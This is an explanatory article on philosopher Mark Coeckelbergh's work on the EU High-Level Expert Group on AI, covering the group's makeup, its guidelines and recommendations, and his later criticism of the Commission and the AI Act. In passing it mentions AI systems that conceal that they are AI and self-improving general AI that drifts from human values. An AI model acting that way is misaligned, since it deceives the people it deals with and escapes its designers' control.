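# Mark Coeckelbergh on the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI and Austria's Robotics and AI Council

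## Coeckelbergh's appointment and the expert group's task

Mark Coeckelbergh is a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna who has advised both the European Union and the Austrian government on artificial intelligence (AI). In June 2018 the European Commission appointed him to its High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG), which had 52 members from companies, universities and civil society. The group wrote the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Ethics Guidelines), published in April 2019, and the Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI (the Policy Recommendations), published that June. Coeckelbergh later publicly criticised what the Commission did with this advice. How far that criticism is justified depends partly on what the Commission had asked for and promised in return, most of which it had put in writing before the group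 first met.

Coeckelbergh has held the chair of Philosophy of Media and Technology in Vienna since 2015. According to the University of Vienna's *Mark Coeckelbergh* profile, he taught at the University of Twente in the Netherlands from 2007 to 2014, and was managing director of the 3TU Centre for Ethics and Technology for the last two of those years. Much of his work concerns the ethics of robots and AI, and his books include *Growing Moral Relations* (2012), *AI Ethics* (2020) and *Robot Ethics* (2022). He co-chaired the robot ethics committee of the IEEE Robotics & Automation Society, an engineers' association, from 2013 to 2015. He is a former president of the Society for Philosophy and Technology. He also sat on the Austrian Council on Robotics and Artificial Intelligence, which advised the Austrian technology ministry.

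### How a Commission expert group works

The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules on the creation and operation* (2016) sets the general rules for expert groups. It defines an expert group as a consultative body that the Commission or one of its departments sets up for advice and that meets more than once. The group may advise on new legislation or on how existing laws and programmes work in practice. The Commission as a whole creates a formal group by its own decision, while a single department can create an informal one if the responsible commissioner and vice-president and the Commission's Secretariat-General agree. The register entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists the AI HLEG as an informal, temporary group under the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology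 (DG CNECT), the department for digital policy.

DG CNECT sought members through a public call that opened on 9 March 2018 and closed a month later. The European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* offered three kinds of seat. Some members would sit in a personal capacity and had to act independently and in the public interest. Others would sit as individuals representing an interest shared by several stakeholders. The remaining seats were for organisations, such as companies, trade unions, academic institutions and consumer associations, each of which would send a representative.

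The Commission required every applicant to have good English and proven competence in AI or a related field, such as law, ethics, philosophy, neuroscience, the arts or labour economics. DG CNECT undertook to seek a balance of gender, age and geographic origin among the individuals it appointed. Members were appointed for two years and received travel costs but no pay.

Only applicants for a personal seat had to declare their interests. A declared interest did not automatically disqualify an applicant. Officials assessed whether it could compromise the person's independence. If so, they could reject the application, exclude the person from certain meetings or votes, or instead offer a seat representing a shared interest. Thierry Breton, then internal market commissioner, assured the European Parliament in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission* (2022) that the Commission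 had scrutinised the declarations for the AI HLEG. Outsiders have been unable to check this because the Commission refused to release the forms on the ground that they held personal data, according to EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022).

Members of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had only limited control over how it ran. DG CNECT convened the meetings, provided the secretariat and appointed the chair on the group's recommendation. Under the rules of procedure it adopted, the group acted at DG CNECT's request. Members were to reach agreement by consensus as far as possible. If they voted, a simple majority decided, and anyone who voted against or abstained could annex their reasons to the document. Deliberations were confidential unless DG CNECT and a majority of members agreed to open them.

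These last rules limit what anyone can infer about Coeckelbergh's own opinions. Consensus among 52 members means only that each could accept the document, and the confidentiality rule conceals who argued for which sentence. Coeckelbergh himself kept his own views separate from the group's document. When the final Ethics Guidelines came out, he said in *AI HLEG publishes Ethics Guidelines* (Coeckelbergh, 2019) that he was proud to have contributed, and referred readers who wanted his personal commentary to his press interviews.

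An expert group's advice does not bind the Commission. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the AI HLEG at DG CNECT, later described its work in her own name in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). She counted around 700 active expert groups and explained that the Commission alone decides what to do with their reports. Few reports become the subject of a Communication, a paper in which the Commission sets out its policy. A Communication needs the agreement of every commissioner's cabinet and every directorate-general, including those the matter does not directly concern, and this can take a long time. In its *Reply by the Commission on a request for information*, which answers an inquiry that the European Ombudsman opened in July 2024, the Commission put the number of groups at about 660 and described itself as "fully independent"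 in how it assesses their views.

In its call for applications to the AI HLEG, the European Commission warned candidates in a footnote that the group's documents "will not bind the Commission to any specific follow up". In the same call, though, it promised that the recommendations would feed into policy development, the evaluation of legislation and a new digital strategy. A member who later found the advice unused could not accuse the Commission of breaking a rule, but could still hold it to this vague promise.

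### The strategy of April 2018 and the two documents

The AI HLEG was part of a larger plan. In October 2017 the European Council, where the leaders of the member states meet, invited the European Commission to put forward a European approach to AI. The Commission responded on 25 April 2018 with a strategy, *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. The strategy had three aims: to boost research, investment and the uptake of AI across the economy; to prepare workers and schools for the changes ahead; and to ensure an ethical and legal framework in line with the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

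The economic worry was that Europe was investing too little in AI. The Commission put private investment in 2016 at €2.4–3.2 billion in Europe and €12.1–18.6 billion in North America, and it wanted public and private investment together to reach at least €20 billion by the end of 2020. It promised draft ethics guidelines by the end of 2018 as a "first step". It said self-regulation could supply a first set of benchmarks, but public authorities had to make sure the regulatory framework was in line with European values and fundamental rights. To do this, it would monitor developments and review existing law "if necessary", but it did not yet promise a law specifically on AI.

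The Commission wanted two documents from the AI HLEG. The Ethics Guidelines were to be voluntary guidance for people and organisations, other than consumers, that develop, deploy or use AI systems. The Policy Recommendations were for EU institutions and member states, so they could include advice on new binding rules. The group also had to steer the European AI Alliance, an open online forum that the Commission launched on the day it announced the group's members, and take account of comments posted there.

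Some critics attacked the Ethics Guidelines for being voluntary. Smuha regards this criticism as misdirected, because the Commission had expressly ordered a non-binding text and had asked the same experts for advice on regulation in the second document. This is a convincing defence of the members, but a weaker one of the Commission, which chose to put the voluntary text first.

In March 2018 the Commission still expected a draft of the guidelines by the summer, but when it announced the group's members in June, the draft was due at the end of the year and the final text in early 2019. According to Smuha, the group had six months from its first meeting to produce a draft and three more to revise it. Nine months is not unusual for an expert group, but the AI HLEG had 52 members and a second report to write. Another Commission group with a nine-month schedule, on digital technology and the labour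 market, had nine members. Critics of the schedule included members of the AI HLEG. The call had mentioned four to seven meetings a year, and the group met nine times before it finished the Ethics Guidelines.

The expert group more or less kept to the dates. The draft appeared on 18 December 2018, the final Ethics Guidelines on 8 April 2019 and the Policy Recommendations on 26 June 2019.

### Who sat on the group

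The European Commission received nearly 500 applications and announced its selection on 14 June 2018 in *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). The call had provided for up to 30 members, but the Commission appointed 52, from 28 countries. Smuha gives the share of women as 44%, while Telecompaper's *EC launches AI Alliance, names 52-strong AI expert group* (2018) reports 30 men and 22 women, or 42%, a difference of one person.

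The balance between companies and everyone else drew more attention. In *No red lines*, the journalists Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google, Airbus and IBM. Including lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. They also counted four experts in ethics and ten organisations that work on consumer protection and civil rights.

Other counts differ, partly because the membership changed. The Commission used a reserve list to replace members who left, and Breton gave the final composition as 50 experts, with 23 from industry, 17 from academia, six from civil society and four from public bodies. EUobserver counted 56 members, perhaps by including people who had left, with 26 from business, 21 academics, six civil society organisations and three public agencies. Industry's share is similar across the counts, at 46% in both of these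 and 50% in Klöver and Fanta's. The figure of ten consumer and civil rights organisations is less certain. Breton's figures give ten only if public bodies are counted with civil society, as Klöver and Fanta may have done.

The Commission had at first planned for more civil society experts and fewer companies, according to internal documents cited by EUobserver. Breton explained the final mix by saying that the group's two documents covered far more than ethics, and that the group needed firms of different types and sizes from different sectors. This explains why there were many companies, but not why there were so few consumer and civil rights groups, since the Commission had gone well past its own limit of 30 members and had room for more of them. The members disagreed about whether industry used its numbers to weaken the Ethics Guidelines.

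Coeckelbergh was one of five philosophers listed in *Philosophers Appointed To High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a report on Daily Nous, a news site for the philosophy profession. The others were Luciano Floridi, professor of philosophy and ethics of information at Oxford; Thomas Metzinger, professor of theoretical philosophy at Mainz; Aimee van Wynsberghe, who taught ethics and technology at TU Delft; and Eric Hilgendorf of Würzburg, whose chair combined criminal law with legal philosophy. Who counts as a philosopher is partly a matter of judgment. The site's editor first left van Wynsberghe out and added her after a reader's question, and Klöver and Fanta describe another member, Virginia Dignum, as an ethicist. On any of these counts, specialists in ethics or philosophy made up only about a tenth of the group, whose first task was to write ethics guidelines.

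Coeckelbergh probably sat in a personal capacity. His own notice of the appointment, *Appointed as member of European Commision's High Level Expert Group*, mentions no organisation that he was to represent. This is weak evidence, because academic institutions could hold seats and send professors to fill them. The Commission had undertaken to publish the names of members with personal seats on its register, but it keeps a closed group's documents there for only five years. For the AI HLEG that period ended in July 2025, and the papers are now available only on request. The type of seat matters somewhat for his later criticism, because members with personal seats had a duty of independence that organisations' representatives did not.

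Coeckelbergh's membership ended in 2020 at the latest. The European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year after the first assembly of the European AI Alliance in June 2019. During that time the group tested and revised its assessment list, a set of questions organisations use to check their own AI systems, and wrote a paper on how its recommendations might work in the public sector, healthcare and manufacturing. The Commission says the mandate ended in July 2020. Karen Yeung, another member, lists her own service as June 2018 to June 2020 in a declaration to the EU's Scientific Advice Mechanism.

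Several biographies of Coeckelbergh still describe his membership as current, which is out of date. They include his University of Vienna profile, CEVAST's *Mark Coeckelbergh* and his entry on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers.

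## How the group wrote its guidelines and recommendations

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence first met on 28 June 2018. At that meeting, a representative of the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies, which also advises the Commission, presented the statement on AI and robotics it had already issued. The members also relied heavily on AI4People, a project that had reduced dozens of published principles to five: do good, do no harm, preserve human autonomy, be fair and operate transparently. The first four come from medical ethics. Floridi was the lead author of the AI4People paper and Dignum a co-author, so the group took its principles partly from its own members' earlier work.

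The first public version was the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), which came out on 18 December after five meetings. It contained the five AI4People principles, ten requirements and a preliminary assessment list. The members wrote above a section on worrying uses of AI and a passage on long-term risks that they had not agreed how far these uses and risks were a concern, and they asked the public for input.

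The consultation ran for six weeks and drew more than 500 comments, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). Member state representatives gave their views at a meeting on 22 January 2019. The comments did not settle the group's own disagreements. Smuha reports that commenters disagreed about long-term risks much as the members did, and that some found the tone too negative while others found it too optimistic. Several people wanted advice on handling conflicts between principles, so the group added a section on trade-offs. Commenters also thought that trustworthy AI "made in Europe" was too narrow an aim, since the same standards should apply to any system used in Europe, wherever it is made.

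Many commenters complained that the draft mixed up ethics and law. It had defined Trustworthy AI by two components, the first of which combined respect for fundamental rights and existing regulation with respect for ethical principles. A company could have read this as making legal compliance part of a voluntary code. Some commenters suspected ethics washing, the use of ethical talk or voluntary guidelines to delay or replace binding law. The group had a small legal task force go through the text and remove this risk. As a result, the final version has separate components for law and ethics, and the group repeated that it did not intend the guidelines to replace or deter regulation.

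The members adopted the final text by consensus after their last meeting about it, on 18 and 19 March 2019. All of them signed it, and none used their right to write a dissenting opinion. On the day it was published, the Commission adopted its own policy paper, which supported the seven requirements and encouraged AI developers and users to apply them.

By signing, Coeckelbergh endorsed the framework as a whole, though according to a statement on the document's first page, members did not necessarily agree with every sentence. The clearest example of such disagreement is Metzinger, who also signed and then attacked the text in the press that same month.

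### From principles to questions

The Ethics Guidelines require Trustworthy AI to be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is partly technical and partly social, since a system can do harm even when its makers mean well. Some commenters had objected that only people can be trustworthy. The group replied in the final text that the term covers the people and organisations that develop, deploy and use a system as well as the system itself.

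The guidelines then go from the abstract to the practical in three chapters. The first sets out four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The final list omits the draft's principle of doing good, which Smuha names as one of the most controversial points in the group's discussions. The second chapter turns the principles into seven requirements, and the third turns them into an assessment list. A comparison with the draft shows that the group got to seven mostly by merging the original ten requirements in pairs. The only real addition concerns society and the environment, which the draft had treated partly under doing good.

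| Requirement in April 2019 | What it covers | Closest match in the December draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resilience to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
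| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, stakeholder participation | Non-discrimination; design for all |
| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | None |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impacts, trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

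The group borrowed the principle of explicability from AI4People, where it means both that people can understand how a system works and that someone can account for what it does. The word alone gives a developer little guidance, but the second chapter turns the principle into the requirement of transparency, which has three parts. Traceability means keeping records of the data and processes behind a system's decisions. Explainability means being able to give reasons for a decision, and communication includes telling people that they are dealing with an AI system.

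The assessment list includes a question on whether the organisation has established measures to ensure traceability. Below the question are suggestions about what to document: how the organisation built or trained the algorithm, which input data it selected and how, how it tested the algorithm, and what decisions the algorithm made, including those it would have made for other groups of users. For example, a bank that screens loan applications with a trained model would record the past loans it used for training and the tests it ran. If the model rejected too many applicants from one district, staff could look for the fault in those records.

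Such records would not tell a particular applicant why the bank refused the loan. That falls under explainability, where the guidelines are weaker. The group wrote that people should be able to demand an explanation when a system has a significant impact on their lives. Klöver and Fanta point out that making an algorithm easier to explain can make it less accurate, and that researchers had no accepted solution. Sabine Köszegi, a professor at TU Wien and a member of the group, told them that the work had above all shown the need for more research on explainability. The traceability question is also weak, because each organisation answers it about its own system and nobody checks the answer.

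The group had doubts about the assessment list. It had planned to test the list on a few real uses of AI before releasing the final document, but did not have time. It therefore published the list in April 2019 as a test version and proposed a trial to the Commission, which agreed. The trial ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations could respond through an online survey, in longer interviews or on the European AI Alliance forum.

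The revised list, called the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, appeared on 17 July 2020 as a document and a prototype web tool. It was still voluntary. Inside Privacy's *EU High-Level Working Group publishes self assessment for trustworthy AI* notes that organisations could add or ignore elements as they saw fit, and that companies had no certificate or other formal way to show that they followed the list. In its December 2018 draft, the group had said that the final guidelines would include a mechanism for organisations to sign up formally.

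### Red lines and long-term risks

Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that he and Urs Bergmann, who developed algorithms for the online retailer Zalando, had the task of defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should rule out altogether. After several workshops, their list included research on autonomous weapons, the scoring of citizens, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry members then pressed for the removal of the terms "red lines" and "non-negotiable" from the whole document, and neither is in the final version. Ursula Pachl of BEUC, the European consumer organisation, also blamed industry and named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the technology lobby association DIGITALEUROPE, who declined to comment.

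The December draft supports part of this account. It covers all four subjects, but under the heading "Critical concerns raised by AI", which suggests that the members had softened the language before the public saw it. The draft sets a firm rule for hidden systems, that people must always know whether they are dealing with a human being or a machine. On scoring, the group wrote in one place that governments should never systematically score citizens, but in another, much weaker passage it mainly asked for transparency and, ideally, a way to opt out. The final text gives hidden systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as examples of concerns in a closing section.

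Taken literally, Metzinger's conclusion that the document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles goes too far. The new section on trade-offs describes some fundamental rights, such as human dignity, as absolute, and an organisation that finds no ethically acceptable trade-off is supposed to stop developing or using the system in that form. But the organisation decides for itself whether it has reached that point. Metzinger did not get the red lines he wanted, which would have settled the matter in advance for certain uses.

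Smuha replies that the consensus rule prevented any bloc from forcing its will on the others. She adds that members often did not divide along stakeholder lines on the most controversial points. Her first argument does not really answer the complaint, because a consensus rule makes it hard to put something into a text against the wishes of a large minority but fairly easy to keep something out. Industry members, who held roughly half the seats, could get rid of the red lines simply by withholding their agreement.

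Her second argument is better, though her examples are general AI and the principle of doing good, and she does not mention red lines. Bergmann's role shows that at least one person from a company helped draw them up. Still, the only detailed accounts of how the terms disappeared come from Metzinger and Pachl, who were on the losing side, and these accounts are hard to check because the meetings were confidential. Industry opposition was probably the main reason the terms disappeared, but there is no proof that it was the only one.

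The argument about long-term risks was different because academics opposed one another. In the draft, the group mentioned three developments it thought very distant: AI with conscious experience, AI that makes and acts on its own moral judgments, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) that improves itself without supervision. AGI means a system that can handle any intellectual task a human can. The group reasoned that a very unlikely event still deserves attention if it could do enough harm. The worry about self-improving AGI was that each generation would design a more powerful one, and that human values might be lost along the way even if the original designers had built them in carefully.

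Metzinger wanted to keep this passage. Klöver and Fanta report that Dignum and Floridi threatened to leave the group if it stayed. Smuha writes that most members accepted the importance of assessing long-term risks in general, but could not agree on whether these particular developments were risks. They argued about it until the last hour of the last meeting. They compromised on a footnote stating that some members regarded such systems as possible long-term concerns and that many others thought them unrealistic. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, who had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out of the guidelines, shared his disappointment.

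In April 2019 Metzinger published his criticism in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel*. Extracts from the article survive as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*. He called the guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague", and the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense", since only humans can be trustworthy. This last objection is unfair to the final text, in which the group had extended the term to people and organisations. He also called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of, but still the best document in the world on the subject, and praised their basis in European fundamental rights.

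The more serious charge was that industry encourages ethical debates to delay regulation. There is some evidence that the group lost time. Klöver and Fanta report that the members broke off their discussion of new laws in November 2018 because they feared missing the Commission's deadline for the guidelines. They observe that this suited DIGITALEUROPE, which saw little need for stricter rules, but the companies had not set the deadline. The delay was also short. In December the group expected to deliver its Policy Recommendations in May 2019, and they came out on 26 June. It is harder to say whether the members would have written stronger recommendations with more time.

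In *How empty is Trustworthy AI?*, Stamboliev and Christiaens (2024) reach a conclusion similar to Metzinger's from the wording alone. They regard "Trustworthy AI" as an empty signifier, political theory's term for a word left vague so that groups with conflicting aims can unite behind it. In their reading, the lawful component belongs to lawyers, the ethical one to ethicists and the robust one to industry, and industry's demands prevail. The term is vague, which probably helped 52 people to sign. But the division into camps is an interpretation, and they concede that the boundary between ethics and industry is blurred in practice. The division also fits the quarrel over AGI badly, because ethicists were on both sides.

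Coeckelbergh's part in the drafting is undocumented. Smuha's account of it does not mention him, nor does Klöver and Fanta's, and he did not co-write the AI4People paper. His position cannot be inferred from his profession, since Metzinger and Floridi are both philosophers and disagreed so sharply about long-term risks that one of them was ready to resign. Coeckelbergh's later published objections concern what the Commission did with the group's advice and do not reveal how he argued in the meetings.

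### The Policy Recommendations

Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl, who had disagreed over the red lines, were jointly responsible for drafting the second document, which contains 33 recommendations. *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, a notice from ALLAI, an organisation Dignum co-founded, gives the number as more than 100, presumably because most of the 33 have several numbered parts. WiredGov's *AI HLEG publishes recommendations for Trustworthy AI* (2019) lists the four areas in which the group hoped for the most benefit: people and society, companies, the public sector, and research. Further chapters of the document cover the data and infrastructure, skills, regulation and money that these areas need.

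Some subjects of the red lines reappeared in the recommendations as proposals for bans and legal duties. ALLAI's selection of notable recommendations starts with a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale. JURIST's *EU policy experts recommending limiting AI surveillance* (2019) reports that the group also proposed a duty of self-identification, which would require anyone who deploys an AI system that could pass for a person to disclose that it is not human.

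The language on surveillance is weaker. The group urged governments to refrain from disproportionate and mass surveillance of individuals, but VentureBeat's *EU AI experts urge nations to avoid mass surveillance* (2019) quotes it as calling a pervasive surveillance system "extremely dangerous if pushed to extreme levels". That wording leaves a government plenty of room to decide that its own system is not extreme.

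The most far-reaching proposals concern AI systems that could have a significant impact on human lives. According to Smuha, the group saw a need to consider legal obligations to make these systems traceable and open to audit, and to have them checked before use. Such obligations would turn some of the voluntary requirements of April into law. An authority could then require a bank to make its loan model traceable, for example, instead of leaving the bank to assess this itself. Inside Privacy's *Two new developments from the EU High-Level Working Group on AI* also mentions a mandatory assessment among the proposals. The group asked lawmakers to examine such duties but did not draft them, and it left open exactly which systems have a significant impact.

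Industry liked much of the group's work. DIGITALEUROPE (2019) highlighted the recommendations for regulation that is proportionate to risk and builds on existing law, for shared European data, and for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can try out new products under a regulator's supervision. The mandatory assessment was less popular, and the British trade association techUK expressed doubts about it.

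Critics from civil society thought the document was too timid. In *European Union more big words on AI but where are the actions*, the digital rights organisation Access Now criticised the emphasis on spreading the use of AI, but acknowledged the call for a ban on scoring and for criteria for drawing red lines. Its policy analyst Fanny Hidvégi was a member of the expert group. She and Metzinger publicly condemned the recommendations, according to Boing Boing's *EU expert panel calls for a ban on AI-based risk-scoring* (2019). Boing Boing also complained that many of the recommendations only called for further study and that the proposed limits on tracking people's emotions were too vague.

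## Coeckelbergh's criticism and what EU law did next

Coeckelbergh assessed the Ethics Guidelines in *Ethics of artificial intelligence* (Coeckelbergh, 2019), published in the journal *Technology and Regulation* on 20 May 2019, six weeks after the guidelines came out. He praised them for going further towards practice than any other policy document he had read. He did not mention in the article that he had signed the guidelines himself, although the journal's web page for it, *Artificial Intelligence* (Coeckelbergh, 2019), lists his membership of the expert group.

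Coeckelbergh was less sure that anything would follow. The Commission had set up procedures to encourage companies and others to adopt the guidelines, but nothing guaranteed that they would. He saw a risk that ethics might then serve as a "fig leaf", making a technology acceptable and profitable without changing how anyone develops or uses it. Metzinger had gone further a month earlier and accused industry of such ethics washing. Coeckelbergh asked whether the Commission would now propose new laws or set up an agency to monitor them.

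Coeckelbergh welcomed the group's attempt to turn explainability into traceability, but asked what traceability means in practice. A person can follow the steps that led to a decision tree's result, but not those that led to a neural network's, so someone has to decide what the network's developers should record instead. He mentioned a proposal for an "ethical black box" that would store a robot's sensor and internal data, much as a flight recorder does for an aircraft. He also supported ethics by design, which means building ethical requirements into a technology during development, but noted that developers cannot foresee all its consequences at that stage and that people cannot put all their values into words.

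His other doubts were political. Responsible innovation is the idea of involving people affected by a technology early enough for them to shape it. Coeckelbergh found it hard to see how this could work while a handful of companies decide the future of AI. Both approaches also assume that somebody will build the technology, and he asked whether halting it was at least possible. He thought the problems needed global rules, a subject he returned to in 2026.

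His book *AI Ethics* (2020) covers many of the same topics. The Delft philosopher Filippo Santoni de Sio reviewed it in *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021* (Santoni de Sio, 2021), and reports that its policy chapters draw on Coeckelbergh's experience as an adviser. In them, Coeckelbergh compares documents from the EU, the United States, China, France and Austria, finds their principles remarkably similar, and argues that the difficulty is putting them into practice. He was not optimistic, and asked why the governance of AI should go better than the slow international response to the environmental crisis.

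The book also suggests where he stood in the expert group's dispute over long-term risks. According to Santoni de Sio, Coeckelbergh considered worries about superintelligence ethically irrelevant for the time being because general AI did not seem close. This put him nearer to Floridi and Dignum than to Metzinger in 2020, though he may have argued differently in the meetings.

### The joint article of 2020

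On 19 February 2020, the European Commission began to address his question about new laws by publishing its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) (the Commission White Paper). A white paper sets out policy options for comment and has no legal force. In this one, the Commission concluded that the EU might need a law specifically on AI. It proposed such a law in April 2021, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in 2024 as the AI Act.

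About two months after the Commission published its White Paper, Coeckelbergh and Metzinger reviewed it in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, an article for Tagesspiegel Background, a briefing service of the Berlin newspaper. They did not say who wrote which part, but its argument for building ethics in at the development stage and the phrase "fig leaf" both appear in Coeckelbergh's article from the year before.

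The proposal the two critics rated highest in the European Commission's White Paper was a conformity assessment, a check that certain AI systems would have to pass before sale. The Commission suggested that it could involve testing, inspection or certification, and could extend to the algorithms and the data used in development. The idea came from the Policy Recommendations of the critics' own group, which is in tension with their complaint that the Commission mostly ignored the group. The AI Act keeps the assessment but weakens it by letting providers assess their own systems, without an outside body, for most of the high-risk uses it lists.

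They also praised the Commission for recognising "mental safety risks", which they connected with Facebook and business models that feed on anger and division. This praise was too generous, because the Commission gave the subject a single sentence, which said it could consider duties for producers and used collaboration with humanoid robots as its example. The AI Act goes further by prohibiting AI that manipulates people or exploits their vulnerabilities in ways likely to cause significant harm. One of the explanatory recitals before its articles includes damage to psychological health in such harm but exempts ordinary lawful advertising, so the ban does not cover Facebook's business model as a whole.

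The praise for linking AI to climate policy was accurate. The Commission wanted developers to consider a system's environmental impact over its whole life, including the resources used in training. But it did not include this in its list of possible legal requirements, and the AI Act leaves environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes of conduct.

### Which AI counts as high-risk

The article's main objection was to how the Commission would decide which systems to regulate. An application would normally count as high-risk only if it belonged to a sector where significant risks are likely and the particular use was also risky. The law would list the sectors exhaustively, and the Commission gave healthcare, transport, energy and parts of the public sector as examples. A hospital's appointment system would belong to a listed sector, but scheduling appointments would not count as a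 risky use. Systems that were not high-risk would remain subject to existing law, and their makers could apply for a voluntary quality label.

Coeckelbergh and Metzinger thought this was far too crude, because applications move from one sector to another, there are many kinds of risk, and levels of risk change over time. They feared a "Trojan horse", with harmful systems entering the market because nobody had flagged them as high-risk.

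The bank that screens loan applications with a trained model shows why they had a point. Finance was not among the Commission's examples. If it stayed off the final list, the bank would not have the new duties, however much a wrong refusal hurt an applicant. The Commission does not seem to have thought this through, since elsewhere in its White Paper it used a rejected credit card application to illustrate human oversight of high-risk AI.

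But the two philosophers left out the exceptions. The Commission would have treated some uses of AI as high-risk in every sector: recruitment, uses that affect workers' rights, remote biometric identification (such as recognising faces in a crowd) and other intrusive surveillance. It also planned to review the list of sectors periodically. The recruitment rule would have covered private employers across the economy, so the article gives the wrong impression that the Commission wanted to leave the private sector alone.

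Members of the expert group could not easily object to sorting AI by risk either. The news agency Agence Europe's *Expert group makes specific recommendations for ethical artificial intelligence* reports that the group had itself advocated risk-based governance in June 2019. According to Eurosmart, a digital security industry association, the group recommended a mandatory assessment for certain high-risk AI applications from the private sector. The dispute was instead about sectors and the choice of only two levels. The Commission itself cited a finer scale, a German advisory commission's proposal for five levels, from no regulation to a complete ban.

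The AI Act meets most of the objection. Lawmakers dropped the double condition and listed specific high-risk uses, grouped into eight areas, in an annex. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is one of these uses, so the bank's loan model is now high-risk. AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products is also high-risk. Outside the high-risk class, the Act bans some practices and requires disclosure for others, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

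Some of the criticism still applies. The Commission can add new uses to the annex, but only within the eight areas, so a danger that arises elsewhere needs new legislation. The provider also makes the first judgment on whether its system is exempt from the high-risk class despite having a listed use, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Systems that profile people, such as the loan model, cannot use this exemption.

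Systems that select posts for social media users are not on the list either, although Facebook was the article's chief example of untrustworthy AI. Another law, the Digital Services Act, requires the largest platforms to assess risks to their users' mental well-being. Some researchers still share Coeckelbergh's concern about the power of a few companies. *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism* (Flores Moleón, 2026) compares the Ethics Guidelines, the AI Act and the voluntary 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, and points to a risk of regulatory capture, in which the regulated companies gain control over the rules.

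The high-risk duties have also yet to take effect. They were due to apply to the uses in the annex from August 2026 and to AI in regulated products from August 2027, but the 2026 amendment moved these dates to December 2027 and August 2028. December 2027 is nine and a half years after the Commission appointed the expert group. The bank must already obey data protection and consumer law, but until then the AI Act does not oblige it to keep the records that the group recommended in 2019. Coeckelbergh's early worry that concern for ethics might not lead to concrete regulation was partly right, because the regulation exists but companies have had a long time without its main obligations.

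### Banned uses and autonomous weapons

The Commission White Paper contained no bans. The Commission promised only a debate about which circumstances, if any, might justify remote biometric identification in public places. *High-risk AI*, by the law firm CMS, notes that a leaked earlier version dealt with surveillance technology more fully. This lends some support to the claim in the Tagesspiegel Background article that crucial issues "were flatly removed", though Coeckelbergh and Metzinger did not specify which issues they meant.

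The AI Act does ban some uses of AI, and these bans have applied since February 2025. They cover certain forms of social scoring, as well as systems that infer emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may not use real-time facial recognition in public, with exceptions such as searching for a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. For these uses, the answer to Coeckelbergh's 2019 question is that a government can halt an application of AI. Several of the bans overlap with the red lines that Metzinger had failed to get into the Ethics Guidelines.

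Coeckelbergh and Metzinger wrote that the Commission had completely ignored autonomous weapons, even though the European Parliament had voted by 566 to 47 in 2018 for a resolution that called for negotiations on an international ban. Their criticism was not strictly accurate, because the Commission stated on the first page that it was not dealing with the military development and use of AI. Yet a footnote said that the European Defence Fund would provide opportunities for AI research, and that such projects should be synchronised with the EU's civilian programmes. The Commission was therefore willing to coordinate military and civilian research while keeping military uses out of its plans for regulation, which makes the objection stronger than it was in the article.

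The two philosophers also asked whether the arms industry had intervened, but offered no evidence. A simpler explanation is that the EU has limited powers over defence and national security remains each member state's responsibility. The expert group seems to have respected this division. *Will the EU face AI's ethical, legal and political challenges*, from COMECE, the body that represents the EU's Catholic bishops, reports that the group called on member states to join the international debate on restricting such weapons and invited scientists and AI experts to discuss a possible moratorium on offensive ones.

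Lawmakers did not change course, and the AI Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever develops or uses them. A recital justifies the exclusion by citing the limits of EU powers and describes international law as the more appropriate framework for AI in the use of lethal force. This legal argument is reasonable, but it does not meet the ethical demand, since the EU could have pressed for a treaty without regulating weapons itself.

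### The claim that ethics had disappeared

The harshest passage in the Tagesspiegel Background article accuses the Commission of purging the document of any substantive ethical position and leaving ethics to industry. The document does not support this accusation. In it, the Commission listed the group's seven requirements and said it had taken the guidelines into account in its proposals for high-risk AI. Human oversight and robustness appear in those proposals under almost the same names. Transparency became duties to keep records and provide information, while privacy and non-discrimination became rules on training data. Only societal and environmental wellbeing had no clear counterpart.

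The Commission also drew on the group's trial of its assessment list, in which more than 350 organisations took part. It concluded from their feedback that existing law did not specifically cover transparency, traceability and human oversight in many sectors. This supported making the voluntary requirements binding rather than leaving them to industry. However, the criticism is fair for AI outside the high-risk class, for which the Commission proposed only a voluntary label.

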